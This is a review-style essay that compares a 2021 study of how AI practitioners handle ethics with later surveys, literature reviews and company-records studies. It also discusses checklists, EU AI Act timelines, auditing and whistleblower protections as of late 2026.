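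They proposed a "chain of assurances". The owner of a dataset, for example, would assure the model's builder that it had the right consents, and the builder would give assurances to the buyer. The Kimberley Process, an international scheme for keeping conflict diamonds out of the market, inspired the idea. Unlike certified diamonds, models and data keep changing, so companies would have to renew the assurances. Digital Catapult admits that the idea was still "ill-defined" and needed testing in real projects.

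The members' other requests resembled those of the survey paper's interviewees. They wanted evidence that ethical work pays, clearer rules on audits, and ethical checks built into the automated process developers use to test and release software. They also wanted a safe place to share what had failed as well as what had worked, which would help correct the bias in a collection of success stories. They did not all agree about standards, which one attendee was wary of.

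### The dispute over checklists

Start-ups often asked for a checklist, but Digital Catapult refused to provide one because it feared that companies would do the minimum to earn a stamp of approval. Morley and colleagues are less strict about this, but they too want discussion to come first.

The practitioners have a good case. A small company needs tasks it can start right away, and a short list could set these out and name who is responsible for each. An enforceable standard would also apply to competitors, which would ease the paper's concern that no company can bear the cost alone. Employees who fear retaliation would benefit too, because it is safer to tell a manager that a product breaks a rule than that it troubles your conscience. Outside auditors also need agreed standards.

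Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors can reply that a ticked box often leaves out the decision that matters. Digital Catapult cites 21 mathematical definitions of fairness that lead to different outcomes, so a box marked "fair" is of little use unless the team explains which definition it chose and why. A rule that every model must leave out race would suit some lenders but endanger some patients. The paper's best evidence is how start-ups treated the GDPR, which already gave them a clear and enforceable standard for data protection. Many behaved as if meeting that standard had settled the ethical questions.

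In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Morley and her co-authors hope developers will come to see ethics frameworks as being as essential as "code review checklists", and they expect that standards may eventually arrive. Many of the framework's questions would also fit on a checklist, such as whether the company has a diversity policy. Morley and her co-authors object to a team answering "yes" and moving on. A list that required a written reason and a named person for each answer would give practitioners most of the clarity they want and still make them think. For the few harms that almost everyone condemns, a firm rule seems better than a discussion, and the paper's image of guardrails allows for that.

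### Law, auditing, insurance and whistleblowing in late 2026

Practitioners have now waited years for enforceable standards, and delays in writing them have held up the law itself. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

- Binding law: The EU now bans nine uses of AI, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It has postponed its duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, partly because the technical standards were late.
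- Auditing: The European Union requires outside assessment for only some high-risk systems, and among the uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, this currently concerns only biometric systems. The EU's AI Office can also appoint independent auditors to help it supervise companies, but they check compliance with the Act rather than with a company's ethical principles.
- Insurance: The AI Act does not oblige developers to insure against the harm their systems cause, so the interviewees' idea remains a proposal there.
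- Whistleblowing in the EU: People who work with providers of general-purpose AI models can report violations anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Legal protection against retaliation has covered reports about breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.
- Whistleblowing in the US: Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October 2026. Most state laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out, so a developer who objects to something lawful but unethical may have no protection.

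## How the findings compare with later studies

Morley and colleagues reported that practitioners valued ethics but seemed to understand it narrowly, lacked time and backing, wanted more practical help than they used, and had rarely used outside checks. Researchers have since collected far more evidence on the first three findings than on the last. Several later papers cite the 2021 study or drew on it to frame their questions. A citation adds no evidence, so later work tests the findings only if it includes new or pooled data that could have contradicted them.

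### Literature reviews

Most later researchers use the term "responsible AI" for company work on the ethical and social effects of AI. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of the people who do this work. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Interviews were the most common method. The 106 interview studies averaged 27 participants, so Morley and colleagues' six interviews were few even for this field.

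The 2021 paper is one of the 161 studies in the review, so the review is not fully independent of it. But removing it would barely change the totals, and Deng and colleagues cite it mainly when discussing how companies consult outside experts.

The review suggests that practitioners' awareness of ethical issues has grown. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who thought fairness or explainability had nothing to do with their work, while more recent participants usually recognise that these issues matter. Most of this evidence compares different groups of people, but Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also described a shift. The 91% of survey respondents who called ethical design very important in 2021 looks high compared with the early studies, which fits the worry that the survey attracted people who already cared about ethics.

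Privacy came first in all four of the reviewed surveys that compared principles, but two ranked fairness and transparency high and two ranked them lower. Early participants often raised privacy because of data protection law in Europe and California. This supports Morley and colleagues' guess that the law drives practitioners' attention better than their own evidence did, at least for privacy.

Deng and colleagues found the same few barriers again and again:

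- More than 120 studies reported that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do the work well.
- More than 120 reported that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development.
- More than 100 reported that guidelines and tools were too general for the product, industry or stage of development.

These figures count the papers that mention a problem, so they don't show what share of practitioners have it. Researchers who ask people about their difficulties will also usually hear about some. Even so, this much agreement across so many companies would be hard to dismiss, and the last two barriers closely match what the 2021 interviewees described.

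The later evidence on lack of expertise changes the paper's account more, because it shows that a team can use a good tool and still end up with false confidence. Morley and colleagues recommended ethics courses, but when they described daily work they focused on the lack of time, support and usable tools. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. In another, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which has the same weakness as leaving race out of a credit model.

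Companies have also changed since 2021. Studies published from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, routine fairness testing and teams that adapt public toolkits to their own products. The finding that few practitioners used practical resources is therefore partly out of date, at least for large companies. Start-ups still find it harder to make room for this work. Most of the reviewed studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score or classify people, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI.

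Later researchers make recommendations that overlap with those in the 2021 paper. They want companies to build ethical work into existing development processes, design tools with the people who will use them, train staff on the job, and give named people the authority to act on concerns. Regulation seems to help practitioners win resources, sometimes before it takes effect. Practitioners often tell managers that ethical work is profitable because it builds customer trust, as Morley and colleagues also argued, but several studies found that this argument tends to produce superficial compliance.

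Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, synthesised the literature and reached a similar diagnosis, identifying four barriers: the perception that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of AI development into separate modules and suppliers, and organisational culture. Ruster argues that technical tools can't address all of these. A better bias measure, for example, is of little use to an employee who lacks the power to delay a release. The problem also isn't unique to AI. Ruster cites a study of large American companies in 1994, which found that most had ethics codes but varied widely in how far they applied them.

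Ruster lists "ethics-as-a-service" among six directions for future work, so the idea has reached other researchers, but Ruster does not test it. In another review, *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* (2025), Sadek and colleagues also blame abstract guidelines and weak internal accountability. These reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they drew on separate ones.

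### A larger survey

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 138 through online forums. They drew on the 2021 paper when writing their questions.

Their sampling is better in one important way. They told people the survey was about AI practices and deliberately did not mention ethics, so people who find ethics tedious had less reason to stay away. The sample is still not random. Participants from Prolific had to use AI tools at least weekly, only 16 participants were in Asia, and about a quarter of all participants had no experience of developing AI. The researchers also removed 24 people whose answers seemed to be AI-generated, and they accept that they may have missed others.

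Among participants with development experience, 92% were at least "somewhat familiar" with privacy as a principle, 89% with transparency, and 76% with democracy and the rule of law, which came last. Privacy also came first in the 2021 study, but the figures there varied far more, from 41% down to 7%. This is probably because Baldwin and colleagues asked what people knew themselves, not what their companies claimed to follow. Being "somewhat familiar" with a principle doesn't require much knowledge of it, and nobody checked whether participants could apply one.

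Managers reported the most familiarity with the principles, and security and privacy specialists reported being the least familiar with most principles other than privacy. These differences were not statistically significant. A person's role accounted for about 3% of the variation in familiarity, but about 15% of the variation in how often people considered ethics in their work. Baldwin and colleagues take this to mean that the norms of a job affect what people do more than what they know, which fits the 2021 paper's emphasis on workplaces.

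People who knew more about AI laws and official frameworks said they considered ethics more often, but years of experience made little difference. Baldwin and colleagues suggest teaching practitioners about these frameworks. That may work, but people who already care about ethics are probably more likely to read about the law.

The survey by Baldwin and colleagues casts further doubt on the 2021 paper's view that the low vote for executives was a sign of weak support from above. Of the 61 managers who answered their question, 64% named upper management, and the same share named the development team. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer survey's respondents were all managers, could choose several answers, and were describing who *is* responsible. Still, the newer figure gives little support to the idea that people in the industry overlook executives.

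Demand for help was stronger than in 2021, when no single resource was ticked as useful by as many as a third of respondents. Sixty percent of developers wanted access to guidelines and best practices, and 55% wanted to work with ethicists and lawyers. Continuing education came last at 39%, even though many studies find that practitioners lack training, so developers' requests may be a poor guide to their needs. The popularity of guidelines also seems to conflict with the 2021 interviewees' weariness with frameworks, unless developers mostly wanted the best practices.

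Views on the burden of ethics work were mixed, as they were in 2021. Of 34 requirements analysts, who specify what a system has to do, 20 thought ethics requirements improved their projects and 10 thought they were a hindrance.

### Company records and outside checks

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) relies mainly on what companies publish, rather than on what employees say in surveys. It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and also uses some companies' answers to a questionnaire, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. According to the launch notice, UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, 44% of the companies reported having an AI strategy, and one in ten had publicly committed to following an AI governance framework.

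This supports the general complaint that companies announce more than they can show, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside them. A company can publish a strategy that its developers never read, or assess its systems carefully and publish nothing. An article from Thomson Reuters states that 72% of the companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the researchers used public records, so they can only say that they found no sign of any.

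Employees gave a very different answer when Baldwin and colleagues asked developers whether their company assessed the ethical risks and impacts of its products. Of the 107 who answered, 65% said yes. Some had ordinary security checks or peer review in mind, which would inflate the figure. The samples also differ, since many companies in the UNESCO study presumably buy AI instead of building it. The true rate of serious assessment could lie almost anywhere between the two results.

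The 2021 paper found that only 6% of respondents had used an external ethics audit, and neither later study retests this directly. About half of the managers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey said their company regularly audited its AI for ethics, but the question did not separate internal from external audits. Deng and colleagues report more internal auditing, but found that algorithm review boards are still rare and often lack clear authority. They also warn that an outside evaluator is not truly independent when the company pays for the work and sets its terms, the problem that *Ethics as a Service* left unsolved.

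### Is there really a gap between principles and practice?

Morley and colleagues start from ethical principles and ask why they aren't put into practice. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) think this is the wrong way to frame the problem. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, technology developers and staff of civil society groups. The field is a clever choice because nearly everyone in it is committed to a moral cause, yet they still disagree about what responsible design requires. In an ordinary company, a researcher could blame profit or indifference when ethics is neglected.

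Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data and problems, rather than starting with finished principles and applying them. Many important decisions also look purely technical. For example, a developer trying to detect trafficking may treat certain features of online escort adverts as warning signs, even though the same features appear in adverts for consensual sex work. That choice affects who comes under suspicion, but a team may discuss it only as a question of accuracy. A person's profession and employer also influence which harms they notice. An investigator may look for evidence for a prosecution, while someone who supports survivors may think first about safety.

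Others have made related criticisms. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, point out that researchers have produced a huge number of toolkits to "bridge" the gap, yet the problem has persisted. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* asks why teams should start with principles when they could start with the problem and then decide which principles are relevant.

This criticism applies to the typology, which sorts tools by principle, and to the 2021 survey. A developer who considers choosing a warning sign a technical matter won't mention it when answering a questionnaire about ethics.

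Morley and colleagues have a good reply, because their framework already relies on discussion in each setting rather than on fixed answers. Practitioners also describe a gap themselves, as the 2021 interviewees did. Cools (2025) interviewed 22 experts at the BBC for *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* and found a "discernible gap" between principles and practice on transparency and explainability. Even Do-Ngoc and Carmel report that teams put off some concerns they have recognised, or never act on them, which is a gap between what people believe they should do and what they build. A company's published principles also give outsiders something to hold it to.

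Each side seems right about a different kind of failure. The 2021 account fits well where people see a problem but lack the time, skill or power to fix it. When nobody sees the problem as an ethical one, the account fits poorly and another toolkit organised by principle is unlikely to help. It is still unclear how common each failure is, because 14 interviews in an unusual field can't show that.

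### Few researchers have tested what works

Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two included controlled experiments. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. The review excluded tool evaluations that did not involve practitioners, so more purely technical tests exist, but they can't show whether a tool changes what a team decides. Vaast's repeated interviews tracked changing attitudes but did not measure the effect of any particular tool or course.

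Nineteen of the studies proposed new tools or processes for a particular product, industry or stage of development. Researchers designed one of them, Farsight, with ten practitioners. It is meant to help teams spot possible harms while they build early versions of a product. Working with practitioners probably makes tools easier to use, but practitioners can like a tool without building anything differently. A stronger test would be to give the 2021 paper's task-tracker prompts to half of a company's teams, chosen at random, and have outside reviewers compare the finished products.

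Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, call the typology "a staple" of the effort to turn principles into practice, but write that developers have yet to adopt such principles and tools. They made their own guide from the typology's 106 methods and tools by dropping those that were no longer available, adding newer ones and writing a section for the self-driving car industry.

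In January 2024, Hladikova and colleagues emailed 40 autonomous driving companies a survey about the guide and received nine responses, two of them incomplete. Respondents found the guide relatable but its language too high-level, and they wanted more precise instructions and examples. The 2021 interviewees had said almost exactly the same about earlier frameworks. Hladikova and colleagues therefore show that the typology has influenced other researchers, but they don't show that companies use it.

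### Finding by finding

None of these researchers tried to repeat the 2021 study. Baldwin and colleagues come closest to an independent test, and Deng and colleagues provide the broadest check. The verdicts below are based mainly on the work of these two groups.

| 2021 finding or claim | Verdict | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners value ethics | Supported | Deng and colleagues find that awareness has grown since the earliest studies |
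| They understand it narrowly, with privacy first | Refined | Privacy still leads, but participants in Baldwin and colleagues' survey also claim to know other principles |
| The law is their main motive | Refined | Regulation draws attention and resources, but so do customer demand and company policy |
| They lack time, money and backing | Supported | More than 120 studies report that companies give the work low priority |
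| Few see executives as responsible | Contradicted, though by a different question | 64% of managers named upper management |
| They want more practical help than they use | Refined | More companies now use tools, but many tools fit poorly and staff often lack the skill to use them |
| Few use external ethics audits | Untested | Later figures do not separate external audits from internal ones |
| The recommended help would improve products | Untested | Only two of 161 studies included controlled experiments |
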